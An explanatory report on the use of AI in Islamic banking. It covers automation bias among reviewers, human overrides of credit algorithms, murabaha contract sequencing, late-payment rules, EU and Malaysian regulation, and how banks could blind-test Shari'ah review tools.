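Lawyers have already relied too heavily on AI in court. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that a King's Counsel, a senior Australian barrister, apologised to the Supreme Court of Victoria after filing submissions in a murder case that cited judgments AI had invented.

An invented court judgment is fairly easy to catch, because anyone who looks it up won't find it. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found misleading summaries harder to detect. One described research tools that cite real cases for principles the cases don't support.

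A Shari'ah reviewer could face the same problem with AAOIFI's Standard 30. A draft might cite the standard as allowing a bank to sell palm oil as its customer's agent, when the standard bars this with one narrow exception. A reviewer who checks only that the standard exists would miss the error and approve the draft.

People may start checking a tool's answers only after they have encountered an error. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 law students in India, in which those who had come across fabricated citations also said they checked more often. But the cause could run the other way, because students who check more will find more fabrications.

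A tool's good record makes it harder to stay careful. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 96% of students accepted a false answer from an assistant that had been right four times in a row, though this group had only 24 people. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in fifty drafts has a similar reason not to check the sources for the next one. If one draft in fifty is wrong and a bank handles 5,000 a year, reviewers who stop checking could miss 100 wrong drafts a year.

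### Many institutions repeat one supplier's error

Suppose ten banks each have a 2% chance of misreading a certain clause. If they review it independently, all ten are extremely unlikely to make the mistake, and a bank that gets it wrong may notice that the others disagree. If all ten accept the verdict of the same tool, which also has a 2% chance of misreading the clause, there is a 2% chance that they are all wrong. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but banks that share the tool won't see any disagreement that could alert them to an error.

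Stock screening already depends heavily on shared suppliers. Before Wahed launched its own fund, it bought shares from two S&P Shariah indices that it did not control, and the new fund followed a FTSE Russell index. If an index provider wrongly classifies a company as compliant, every fund that copies the index is likely to buy its shares. Similarly, the screen of American shares that used a 33% limit instead of AAOIFI's 30% would pass that error on to any app built on its results.

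It is hard to know how often this happens, since nobody may notice an error that everybody shares. Sharing a supplier also has advantages, because the supplier can correct a mistake for all its customers at once and may be able to afford more scholars than a small bank can. But a Shari'ah board should treat agreement among ten banks that use the same tool as a single opinion.

### Would reviewers lose their skill?

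Reviewers who stop reading contracts closely may get worse at it. Junior reviewers may never become good at it if a tool writes all the first drafts. Routine drafting is one way to get the practical experience that al-Nawawi's source expected of a mufti.

The idea that relying on AI weakens Shari'ah reviewers' own skills is still a hypothesis, but medicine offers some evidence. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, doctors found growths in about 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and about 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could explain some of the drop. The result also may not apply to Shari'ah review, because spotting a growth on a screen is a different skill from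 reading a contract.

The court experiment can't settle the question for document review, because it lasted only four hours and the students who had the assistant never had to work without it afterwards.

### The cost of refusing a useful tool

Human review without AI also misses many errors. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled for the creditor because the debtor didn't respond. Of these, 4% had defects serious enough to prevent judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% needed correcting before judgment. In a sample of 92 requests for judgment, six had serious defects, but the court had rejected none for failing the requirements checked in the audit.

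Shari'ah review could have a similar gap if staff can read only a sample of files. Suppose a bank has 1,000 house sales, and in 50 of them the customer signed the resale contract before the bank owned the house. Reviewers who read 100 files at random would see about five of these and might spot four, leaving 46 undetected. A tool that checks the dates in every file and flags 40 of the 50 would leave ten undetected, even if reviewers relied on it so much that they never opened an unflagged file. The comparison would be less favourable to the tool if it missed the most serious breaches, or if the bank stopped looking for problems that don't show up in the dates.

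Customers can also lose by going without advice. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) estimates that following language models' advice would bring most survey respondents closer to what economists recommend over a lifetime. They would keep larger savings, be more likely to own diversified share funds, and hold a smaller proportion of shares as they aged. This estimate assumes that people follow the advice, and doesn't show that they do. General advice also may not mention that a Muslim saver needs an account that pays no interest and a fund that her Shari'ah board accepts.

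How much a chatbot helps a customer depends on what she would otherwise do. If she can easily ask a scholar at her bank, she gains little by asking a chatbot and could be misled. If she lives far from any qualified scholar, she might otherwise follow a stranger's advice on a forum or sign the contract without asking anyone. A chatbot that explains what murabaha requires and suggests asking the bank when it bought the house could then prevent a mistake, though she shouldn't treat its answer as a ruling.

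## How much of a financing decision can be left to an algorithm?

An algorithm can do much of the work of predicting whether a customer will pay. But an Islamic bank also has to decide whether it may sell these goods to this customer in this way and how it must treat her if she later falls behind, and it can't settle either question by predicting repayment.

Suppose a baker in Kuala Lumpur wants an oven that costs 50,000 ringgit. Her bank offers to buy it and resell it to her through murabaha for 56,400 ringgit, payable in 24 monthly instalments of 2,350. The bank's credit software gives a 97% chance that she will pay in full.

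| Judgement | What the bank needs to know | What the 97% contributes |
|---|---|---|
| May the bank sell her the oven this way? | What the oven is for, the Shari'ah committee's rules, and when the bank bought the oven | Nothing |
| Is she likely to pay? | Her income, debts and payment history | An estimate, if the software is well calibrated |
| What if she misses a payment? | Whether she is unable or unwilling to pay | Very little |

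Software that predicts a 97% chance of repayment for a customer financing an oven would give the same score to a pork-pie maker with equally good accounts, although Shari'ah prohibits financing pork production. The score would also be the same if the bank sold the oven before owning it, which would make the contract invalid. Training the software on more repayment records wouldn't help it detect either problem, because customers with invalid contracts pay the same instalments as everyone else.

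### Selling the oven in the right order

The baker's murabaha should go roughly like this:

1. She applies, and promises to buy the oven from the bank once the bank has it.
2. The bank checks her credit and approves her.
3. The bank buys the oven from a dealer and takes possession, physically or constructively.
4. The bank and the baker agree the resale, with the cost and profit stated.
5. She receives the oven and starts paying.

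A conventional lender wants the borrower's signature before it releases any money. If an Islamic bank reuses software designed for that sequence, the baker might sign the resale contract on her phone at 10:00 and the bank might order the oven at 10:05. The bank would then have sold something it didn't yet own, as in the house sale described earlier, and its 6,400 ringgit profit would be at risk. If 2,000 similar customers used the same workflow, 12.8 million ringgit of profit would be in doubt, even if they all paid on time.

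Banks have a commercial reason to want the signature early, because if the baker changes her mind after step 3, the bank is left with the oven. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's 1988 resolution on murabaha addresses this risk through the promise in step 1. A customer's one-sided promise can bind her legally once the bank has incurred costs because of it, and the bank can then claim its actual loss if she backs out. A programmer who merges the promise and the sale into one signature, to save the customer a step, removes the separation that the arrangement depends on.

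The timing of the credit check matters too. If the software scores the baker again just before the final contract and now rejects her, a conventional lender could keep its money, but the Islamic bank would already own the oven.

A fixed rule could prevent most of these mistakes by blocking the resale contract until the system has a record of the bank's purchase and possession. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a sufficient record. For example, the dealer's invoice may prove that the bank has paid, even though the dealer's terms transfer ownership only on delivery.

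If software makes both contracts without an employee, the bank also has to establish who agreed to them. Zulkepli and colleagues argue that AI has no legal capacity in Islamic law, so a person or institution remains responsible for what it does. They want banks to examine whether automated contracts satisfy the requirements of agency, consent and intention. A bank might meet these requirements by authorising purchases in advance within set limits, but its Shari'ah committee would have to accept that.

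### When loan officers can overrule the algorithm

Algorithms have a good record at predicting who will pay. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human and algorithmic decisions in a randomised experiment on American car loans. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Human underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones. This counts against the common proposal that software should handle the easy cases and people the hard ones.

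That experiment compared people with a machine, but in most banks an officer sees the machine's recommendation and can change it. This arrangement has had more mixed results.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 small-business loans that a Chinese lender approved in 2024. An AI system analysed more than 20,000 variables for each applicant and recommended whether to lend and on what terms. The lender then assigned each case at random to one of 24 loan officers, who met the applicant online for about 30 minutes and made the final decision.

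| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The officers' decisions earned about 9% more profit than the AI's on average, but less on about 43% of the loans. The officers also approved limits about 27% higher, so on these averages they earned less per yuan of credit approved. The AI's profit is an estimate that assumes each borrower would have been just as likely to default on the AI's terms. Very few borrowers failed to repay their principal, so the study couldn't test whether officers predicted default better than the AI.

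Officers in the study added more value when their notes recorded things the AI would have had trouble learning, such as a borrower's business prospects, support from her family, or the explanation for a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the borrower's home town, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working at peak hours or around public holidays. They also did worse when they asked for figures the AI had already processed, which the researchers interpret as distrust of the algorithm.

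Halfway through the year, the lender began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, personal ties and targets did less harm and the officers' extra information became more valuable, but fatigue and distrust of the algorithm did more harm.

An older experiment, reported in *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), is closer to murabaha because it involved 428 companies that sold goods to other businesses on credit. A random half of them received a slider for adjusting an algorithm's recommended credit limits. The adjustments improved credit risk only for private customers with no public accounts and no social media presence. Where sellers were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but also won more future orders. They may have accepted the risk to get the business.

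Explanations seem to help officers choose which recommendations to overrule. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) varied how much information loan evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone, and evaluators were best at spotting the algorithm's mistakes when its reasons contradicted each other. A hypothetical example is software that rejects the baker and gives her rising sales as a reason.

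Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that seeing the algorithm's reasons made evaluators better at choosing when to disagree with it, though they didn't disagree much more often. The lender rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, but too much disagreement made decisions worse.

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) ran a related field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators did not improve on the machine when they had only extensive information or only machine explanations, but with both they significantly reduced defaults. The two experiments share two researchers, so confirmation from another team would be valuable.

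In the baker's case, this evidence supports letting an officer overrule the software for a reason that she can write down and that was missing from the software's data, such as a new contract to supply a school. It gives much less support to overruling the software on a general feeling that the baker is reliable, particularly if the officer and the baker are from the same town and it is the last week before a holiday.

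### Does a human check remove bias?

Putting a person in charge of an algorithm doesn't reliably make its decisions fairer. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,411 banking and recruitment professionals in Italy and Germany. The bankers chose between pairs of loan applicants. These applicants were real people who had earlier played a lending game, and each banker earned money according to how much one of their chosen applicants had repaid.

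Some participants worked alone, while others got recommendations from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. Although the researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, these users followed it as readily as others followed the fair one.

Participants favoured women when they had no AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic AI. The fair AI didn't reduce bias by nationality, partly because participants overrode it to suit their own preferences. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following the AI. Participants who were meant to check the AI therefore let some of its bias through and added some of their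 own.

Lu and Zhang's result was more encouraging, since the evaluators who had both rich information and explanations also narrowed gender gaps. But *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on using AI without discrimination, reports that most overrides by lenders are no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage.

American mortgage data suggest that this isn't a rule for all lending. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that measurable risk factors explained most of the racial gap in refusals. Risk factors missing from their data explained at least part of the remaining one to two percentage points. Automated systems that didn't know applicants' race were also less likely to approve minority applicants, because they tended to have lower credit scores and more debt. Removing the officer, or hiding race from the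 software, wouldn't close a gap caused by those differences.

### Credit scoring in Islamic banks

None of these experiments took place in an Islamic bank. Zulkepli and colleagues describe how AI could use utility payments and mobile phone use to score people with little borrowing history. The baker might benefit if she has never borrowed but has always paid her electricity bill on time. This is a proposal, though, and they report no default rates from a bank that has tried it.

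There is little research on AI in Islamic finance as a whole. Azwar, Usman and Abdullah (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and Islamic finance*, searched the Scopus database for work published from 2015 to March 2025 and found 45 articles, mostly conference papers. The true number is probably higher, because their search terms would have missed a paper that mentioned only "machine learning" and "Islamic banks". They cite one measured result, from 2018, in which neural networks beat another method at forecasting Islamic banks' profit-sharing ratios, which is a different task from predicting whether a customer will pay.

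There appears to be no published field test of AI credit scoring in an Islamic bank that reports how many customers later defaulted. Results from conventional lenders are a reasonable starting point, since a baker's cash flow doesn't depend on the form of her contract, though the contract might affect how reliably she repays. If late charges go to charity and the debt can't grow, some customers who are short of cash may pay their other creditors first. A model trained on conventional loans would then underestimate late payment at an Islamic bank. Other customers may pay more reliably because they regard the debt as a religious obligation. A bank could test for these effects by comparing the model's predictions with its own repayment records.

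Those records show only what happened to customers the bank accepted. If the software wrongly rejects the baker, the bank will have no payment record that could reveal the mistake.

### When the baker misses a payment

Suppose the baker pays for eight months and then misses an instalment. If a 97% score is accurate, about three in 100 customers with that score will fail to pay in full, and the score doesn't show why.

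In Islamic law, it matters why a debtor hasn't paid. Under verse 2:280 of the Qur'an, creditors should give a debtor in hardship time until things are easier, though forgiving the debt as charity is better. Jurists generally consider the extra time obligatory when the debtor can't pay, and forgiveness recommended. According to a well-known hadith, it is unjust for someone who can pay to delay. The bank may therefore press for payment if the customer has the money, but must otherwise wait.

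Telling them apart is difficult. Many classical jurists required evidence of hardship from someone whose debt came from buying goods, because the buyer had received something of value. The baker might show that her sales had halved after a road closure. Software could help by finding the fall in her bank statements before she called, but it could also misread the statements if her customers had switched to paying cash or she had moved her takings to another bank.

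Even a fairly accurate classifier would make a worrying number of mistakes here. Suppose 100 customers miss a payment, of whom 70 can't pay and 30 won't. The classifier correctly identifies 90% of those who can't and 80% of those who won't. It labels 31 customers unwilling, but seven of them, nearly a quarter, are in hardship. If the bank acts on the label without speaking to them, it will press those seven for payment when it owes them more time.

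Late charges raise a separate problem. At a conventional rate of 18% a year, an instalment of 2,350 ringgit that is three months late would cost the baker about 106 ringgit extra. After a murabaha sale, the price she owes is a fixed debt, and increasing it in return for more time is riba. AAOIFI's standard on debtors who delay payment forbids the bank from charging compensation for late payment. It allows a clause in which the customer undertakes to give money to charity if she pays late despite being able to pay on time. Malaysia's central bank is more permissive and lets Islamic banks keep limited compensation for actual loss, while any penalty beyond that goes to charity.

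A program that adds 106 ringgit to every late account and books it as income would break both sets of rules. Sending the money to charity would solve only part of the problem, because the program would still charge people who can't pay, and AAOIFI's clause is aimed at those who can. Software that offers the baker another year for a higher total price would also break AAOIFI's standards, even if she accepted.

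The Chinese lender's procedure shows how different collections can be when the only aim is recovery. Chen and colleagues report that the company considers a loan in default once a payment is more than ten days late. An employee first tries to negotiate a new schedule, and then collectors contact and visit the borrower. If they still cannot reach her or she refuses to pay, they may put pressure on her through relatives, acquaintances or business partners, and finally sue. The company generally gets at least its principal back.

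In data from such a company, a borrower who paid from her savings and one whose brother paid out of shame might both appear as successful recoveries. A model trained to maximise profit on this data could learn to favour customers on whom pressure works. An Islamic bank that bought such a model would need to know how the lender collected its debts as well as how accurately the model predicted repayment.

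### The law on delegated credit decisions

European law deals mainly with predicting whether borrowers will repay. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. Lenders used to answer simply that a credit agency only supplied a score and the bank made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected that answer in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the court noted that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

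The court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. If the score didn't count as a decision, OQ would have lost rights to information that the GDPR attaches to automated decisions. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the customer never invokes it. Exceptions exist, for example where the customer explicitly consents. The court sent the case back to Wiesbaden to decide whether an exception in German law applied.

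If the baker lived in Frankfurt, an officer's signature on her refusal wouldn't necessarily take the decision outside Article 22. That would depend on how far the bank relies on the score. A bank would have a better argument if its officers interviewed applicants and sometimes approved people the AI had rejected, as those in the Chinese study did, than if they nearly always confirmed the score. The court didn't say what percentage of scores officers could confirm before Article 22 applied.

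The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, which it classes as high-risk. Suppliers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Lenders must assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

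*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses the Act's explicit mention of automation bias. Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment suggests that warning overseers about a system's faults may not be enough. Their participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

Both European laws protect individuals, so they would cover the baker if she trades in her own name, but not a company that applies to finance the same oven. Neither law deals with whether her murabaha is valid.

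Malaysia's law is stronger on the validity of the contract than on the score. Its Personal Data Protection Act 2010 has no general equivalent of Article 22 and doesn't cover information that licensed credit agencies process for credit reporting. The Credit Reporting Agencies Act 2010 lets people see and correct what an agency holds about them. That would help the baker if the agency still listed a debt she had already paid, but not if the model had weighed accurate data badly.

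The legal duties to stop, report and correct a Shari'ah breach apply whether a clerk or a program made the mistake. If a bank's software had been selling ovens before the bank bought them, the bank would have these duties no matter how well the software predicted which customers would pay.

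## How could scholars and regulators test whether a tool deserves trust?

Scholars can test a tool by judging a set of cases without seeing its answers, then comparing their judgements with the tool's. A few hundred varied cases can show that mistakes on familiar products are rare, but even a perfect score is little evidence about products that weren't in the test. No Islamic finance regulator or standard-setter appears to require such a test yet.

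### Running a blind test

Suppose a Malaysian bank resells 5,000 houses a year through murabaha and wants a tool to check every file, including the purchase records, before the customer signs. It could test the tool like this:

1. The Shari'ah committee writes down the task and the standard. A test can answer "Does this file meet the committee's current murabaha rules?" but not "Is this halal?" The committee also sets the pass mark now, before anyone is tempted to adjust it.
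2. The bank collects files that its committee or reviewers have already decided, including rejections. Some should date from after the model's training ended.
3. At least two scholars decide each file again, separately, without seeing the earlier decision or the tool's verdict.
4. The tool judges the same files in the form it would receive them in ordinary use, bad scans included.
5. A panel re-reads every file on which the tool and the scholars disagree, without knowing which verdict came from the tool, and grades each error by the harm it would do.
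6. The bank compares the tool's record with how often the scholars agree with each other.

Testing on recent files guards against memorisation, since a model may have been trained on published fatwas and resolutions. If a tool gets 97% of the older files right and 85% of the newer ones, 85% is probably the better estimate of its accuracy on next year's files. A bank's internal decisions are unlikely to be on the web, but the supplier may have used them to adjust the tool. If the tool searches an archive, the testers also have to remove the test decisions from it.

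A scholar who sees "compliant, 94%" before he reads the file may go along with it, as students did with a persuasive assistant in the experiments described earlier. The test would then count his deference as evidence that the tool was right.

Scholars also make mistakes. If their verdicts are wrong on 2% of 300 files, a perfect tool will appear to make six mistakes, so the panel needs to re-read the files on which the tool and the scholars disagree. But re-reading only those files can raise the tool's score and never lower it. The panel should also re-read a random sample of the files on which they agree, in case both made the same mistake.

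The committee could set a separate limit for each kind of error (the numbers here are only illustrations):

| Error | Example | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| False clearance that spreads | The tool clears a new template that makes customers bear losses before delivery | None in the test |
| False clearance of one file | It clears a resale that the customer signed before the bank owned the house | Under 1% of defective files |
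| False rejection | It rejects a valid file because the purchase date is hard to read | Under 5% of valid files |
| Right verdict, wrong support | It cites a clause that doesn't exist | Under 2% of all files |

Testers can use agreement among the scholars to see how much of the tool's error rate comes from hard questions. Suppose the scholars give the same verdict on 276 of 300 files and split on the other 24. Two tools each match the panel's final answer on 92% of the files. The first disagrees with the panel only on the 24 disputed files, where it took the side the panel rejected. The second disagrees on 24 files where the scholars were unanimous, so it made mistakes that none of them made. Raw agreement also looks high when nearly every file is compliant, so testers should report a measure that corrects for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa.

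### How many cases are enough?

If a tool's true error rate is p, its chance of getting n independent cases all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate. The bound is about 1% after 300 cases without an error and about 10% after 30. It is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

A tool that was wrong 1% of the time would still get through 300 cases without a mistake about one time in twenty, so a clean run is good evidence of a lower error rate but not proof. One mistake in 300 raises the 95% upper bound on the error rate from about 1% to about 1.6%, and three mistakes raise it to about 2.6%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a mistake.

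A false clearance can only happen on a defective file. If 30 of the bank's 300 files are defective, a tool with a perfect score might still miss up to about 10% of defective files in future, because it was tested on only 30 of them. If 5% of the bank's 5,000 yearly files are defective, that would be up to 25 false clearances a year.

A bank that wants the 1% bound for false clearances needs about 300 defective files, and a careful bank may not have that many. Scholars could make some by altering valid files, such as by swapping the purchase date and the signing date. Artificial defects may be easier to spot than real ones, though, so testers should report results for the two groups separately.

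The formula also assumes the cases are independent. Suppose the 300 files use only six contract templates, and the tool's mistakes come entirely from misreading templates. The bank has then effectively tested only six cases, and if it finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 39%. Testing more files from the same templates wouldn't lower that bound.

A random sample can also miss rare structures. Suppose ten of the 5,000 files each year involve flats that the developer hasn't finished, and the tool gets all ten wrong. A random sample of 300 files has a better than even chance of containing none of them. Testers therefore have to look for unusual files deliberately and report the results for each type. If they find too few files of one type to judge how well the tool handles it, they should report that type as untested.

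A sample of old files cannot show how high the tool's error rate might be on a new product. If the bank adds a clause in June that lets customers postpone payments for a fee, the files from January to May contain no evidence about how the tool will assess it. The fee might be riba, and a tool that has processed thousands of valid contracts from this bank could easily treat the clause as routine.

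### Changing the question

Some weaknesses show up only when testers alter a case and watch what happens to the verdict. They could take 50 files and make these changes:

- Describe the same facts in different words, including a version that adds "our committee approved a deal like this last year". The verdict should stay the same.
- Put the file into each language that the bank uses. At least some of the files should be originals in that language, because Togmanov found that models' confidence differed between translated and native questions.
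- Remove the date on which the bank bought the house. The tool should ask for it. In other files, the testers should remove an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the front door, because otherwise a tool that always asked for more information would pass.
- Refer to a resolution that doesn't exist. The tool should fail to find it, and say so.

Testers should also open every source the tool cites and check that it supports the point. They can check without a scholar's help whether the verdict changes when the same facts are reworded. If it reverses in four of the 50 files, the tool gave at least one wrong verdict in each of those four.

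El Amrani, Vakayil and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Domain-specific Large Language Models for Islamic Studies*, explain why the usual automatic measures of language models aren't enough. One measure, BLEU, counts how many word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. "The bank must own the house before reselling it" and "The bank need not own the house before reselling it" share most of their words, so BLEU could give a dangerous answer a fairly good score.

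El Amrani and colleagues propose a Fiqh Accuracy Score to compare a model's answers with a collection of scholars' opinions, along with measures of consistency and reliability. They also want a board of scholars and AI experts to audit such systems periodically. They describe these measures as proposals, so readers shouldn't take a vendor's "fiqh accuracy" figure as the result of an established test.

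### Testing again after a change

A supplier can replace the model behind a tool without the bank noticing, so the bank needs a contract that obliges the supplier to announce changes and keep the old version running until the bank has tested the new one. Under the Islamic Financial Services Board's *Guiding Principles for Effective Supervision of Sharīʻah Governance* (2025), a standard for financial supervisors, contracts with outside providers should spell out Shari'ah requirements and each side's role, so a clause on updates would fit there.

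The bank should also repeat the test when somebody changes the tool's instructions, adds documents to its archive, or issues a new edition of the standard or the contract template. After a small change, the bank may need to retest only the files that the change could affect.

Comparing the total scores of a tool's old and new versions can miss errors introduced by an update. If each version makes three mistakes in 300 files, but on different files, the update has created three new errors. Reviewers who had learned to double-check the kinds of files the old version got wrong would now be checking the wrong ones.

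Test files also become less useful with repeated use, because a supplier who learns which files the tool got wrong can fix those answers without improving the tool on others. The bank should keep some files secret from the supplier and replace part of the set every year with recent cases.

### Auditing what the tool has cleared

Once the tool is in use, its rejections will get attention because customers and sales staff complain about them, but few people complain about clearances. To find false clearances, scholars have to read a random sample of cleared files, including ones the tool marked as low risk.

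Suppose they read 25 files a month, or 300 a year. If an update raises the share of wrong clearances to 4%, one month's sample has a 64% chance of including at least one wrong clearance. After three months the chance is 95%, but by then the tool will have cleared roughly 50 defective files. A bank that can't accept that delay could read more files in the weeks after every update, when a sudden change is most likely.

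The audit also needs good records. A scholar who questions a verdict a year later should be able to find:

- the documents that the tool received and the facts it extracted from them
- the edition of the standard and the version of the model
- any passages that the tool retrieved
- the original verdict, with its stated confidence and reasons
- the name of the person who accepted or changed the verdict, and why

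Saving the original output matters because a language model can give a different answer when run again. Each kind of error needs a different fix, and with these records the scholar can tell whether the tool misread a date, searched an outdated standard or drew the wrong conclusion from the right text.

Existing rules already call for records of human rulings. When a Malaysian institution submits its Shari'ah committee's decisions to Bank Negara Malaysia, the central bank, the records must include the main deliberations and the rationale. The IFSB wants institutions to document how they obtained each ruling, partly so that they can't quietly shop around for a favourable one. A bank that tried four AI tools and kept the verdict it liked would be doing much the same thing, and a complete log would reveal it.

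### Is a good explanation enough?

Suppose the tool clears a file with the explanation that the bank bought the house on Monday and the customer signed on Wednesday. A reviewer can check both dates in a minute. If they are right, the explanation supports this verdict.

A tool's explanation may not show how it reached its verdict. A language model generates its reasons as plausible text, like the rest of its answer. It might clear a contract because nearly every contract on the same template is valid, and then produce a reason that sounds suitable.

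Testers can check whether a tool uses the order of the purchase and resale dates by swapping them in 50 valid files and changing nothing else. If the tool still clears 40 of the files, it wasn't using the order reliably. Its explanations of the original files were true, but they were no evidence that it would catch a resale dated before the purchase.

By contrast, when a fixed-rule screening program reports that a debt ratio of 31.25% exceeds a limit of 30%, that comparison is how it reached the verdict. A contract tool that uses a fixed rule for dates and a language model for wording should show the reviewer which one produced each finding.

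Human scholars surely also sometimes give reasons that don't reflect how they reached a conclusion, but colleagues can question a scholar and hold him to those reasons in the next case. Reasons that a reviewer has checked can justify accepting one verdict, whoever or whatever wrote them, but the bank needs a test record to justify accepting the next hundred verdicts unread. A tool with a good test record and terse explanations therefore deserves more trust than an untested tool with eloquent ones.

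### What current rules require

AAOIFI's governance and Shari'ah standards bind institutions only where a regulator adopts them. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *AU-1.1.24*, for example, requires Islamic investment firms to follow the relevant AAOIFI standards and to keep a Shari'ah board that verifies their operations. If such a firm acted on a tool's faulty verdict, it would still be responsible for complying.

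On 31 December 2025, AAOIFI (2025) issued new requirements for auditing Shari'ah compliance. The same day, AAOIFI (2025) exempted institutions from a separate external Shari'ah audit if they already undergo an audit under its other requirements, apparently to avoid duplication. An auditor checking compliance could reasonably ask for a tool's test results. But AAOIFI doesn't seem to have a governance standard on AI, and Zulkepli and colleagues cite only a 2025 academic proposal for one.

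The IFSB's July 2025 standard is guidance that national authorities apply as they see fit, though it recommends that supervisors implement it by January 2027. It doesn't mention AI, but several of its principles would apply to a tool. An institution's directors bear ultimate responsibility for its Shari'ah governance, and the institution stays fully accountable for work it outsources. It should investigate a provider before signing and monitor the provider's work afterwards. Supervisors may also expect openness about the tools and data sources used for investment screening.

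The IFSB says supervisors should expect to hear about every breach of Shari'ah requirements, however small. This general reporting principle may be the most useful one for catching AI errors. If the reports also named the software involved, a supervisor could notice that five banks with the same supplier had made the same mistake, which none of the banks could see alone.

In Malaysia, the central bank's 2019 Shari'ah governance policy marks each paragraph as a binding standard or as guidance, and breaking a standard can lead to enforcement. Skrine's *BNM issues Policy Document on Shariah Governance* notes that the policy applies to Shari'ah committee members as well as institutions. The committee is accountable for the accuracy of its decisions and must follow a robust method. The policy also covers responsibilities that the committee delegates to "any persons or functions", but it is unclear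 whether software could be either. The safest reading is probably that the committee has delegated the work to the department that runs the tool. The committee's charter would then have to set out what the department may clear, and the department would have to report back.

Bank Negara Malaysia published a discussion paper on AI in finance on 5 August 2025. HHQ's *Bank Negara Malaysia's Discussion Paper* describes it as non-binding, and Rajah & Tann Asia's *Bank Negara Malaysia Issues Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence* calls it exploratory. The central bank asked whether its existing rules, which don't single out any technology, were broadly sufficient for AI.

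ASIFMA (2025), a trade association for financial firms in Asia, answered that they were. It recommended that any AI rules cover only tools that customers use directly, not internal ones. Its view isn't neutral, because its members would bear the cost of wider rules, but it also points to Singapore and Hong Kong, where some AI guidance is already limited in this way.

For Shari'ah compliance, that would be a poor place to draw the line. A contract-review tool is internal, yet one mistake about a template can reach thousands of customers. The exclusion would also leave out much of what banks do with AI at present. Bank Negara Malaysia's *Advancing banking governance and financial innovation Malaysia and Asia* (2026), a speech from September, reports that over 70% of the country's financial service providers have at least one AI application, and that institutions have so far concentrated on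 uses with internal value. (The figure covers conventional as well as Islamic providers and isn't specific to Shari'ah work.)

The Central Bank of the UAE's standard on Shari'ah governance sets minimum requirements for all Islamic financial institutions, covering all their activities and operations. Those operations include judgements made by software as well as by clerks, so the institution would have to answer for a tool's verdict. Where the standard lists minimum measures, the central bank may add others, so it could presumably require a test of AI tools without writing a new standard.

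Indonesia's financial regulator, OJK, sets binding rules for online lending platforms in Regulation No. 40 of 2024, which replaced a 2022 regulation. In Republika's *Ketika Algoritma Bertemu Fatwa* (2026) ("When the algorithm meets the fatwa"), Mulya Effendi Siregar, who chairs the board of commissioners at the Islamic bank BTPN Syariah, describes an app that approves Shari'ah financing within seconds, without a supervisory board examining the contract. He asks who is guarding compliance when a machine decides. A board doesn't need to read every contract if it has approved the template and the order of the software's steps, but somebody has to check that the app still follows both.

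| Rules | Binding? | Do they cover AI? | Who answers for a wrong verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAOIFI governance standards | Where a regulator adopts them | No AI standard found | The institution, under the local regulator's rules |
| IFSB standard for supervisors | No | Not by name | The institution, with its directors ultimately responsible for governance |
| Malaysia's Shari'ah governance policy | Yes, apart from the guidance | Through general duties | The Shari'ah committee for its decisions, the directors for oversight |
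| Malaysia's AI discussion paper | No | Yes | It creates no duties |
| UAE Shari'ah governance standard | Yes | Through general duties | The institution |
| OJK's 2024 regulation | Yes, for online lending platforms | It concerns lending through technology | An open question, in Siregar's view |

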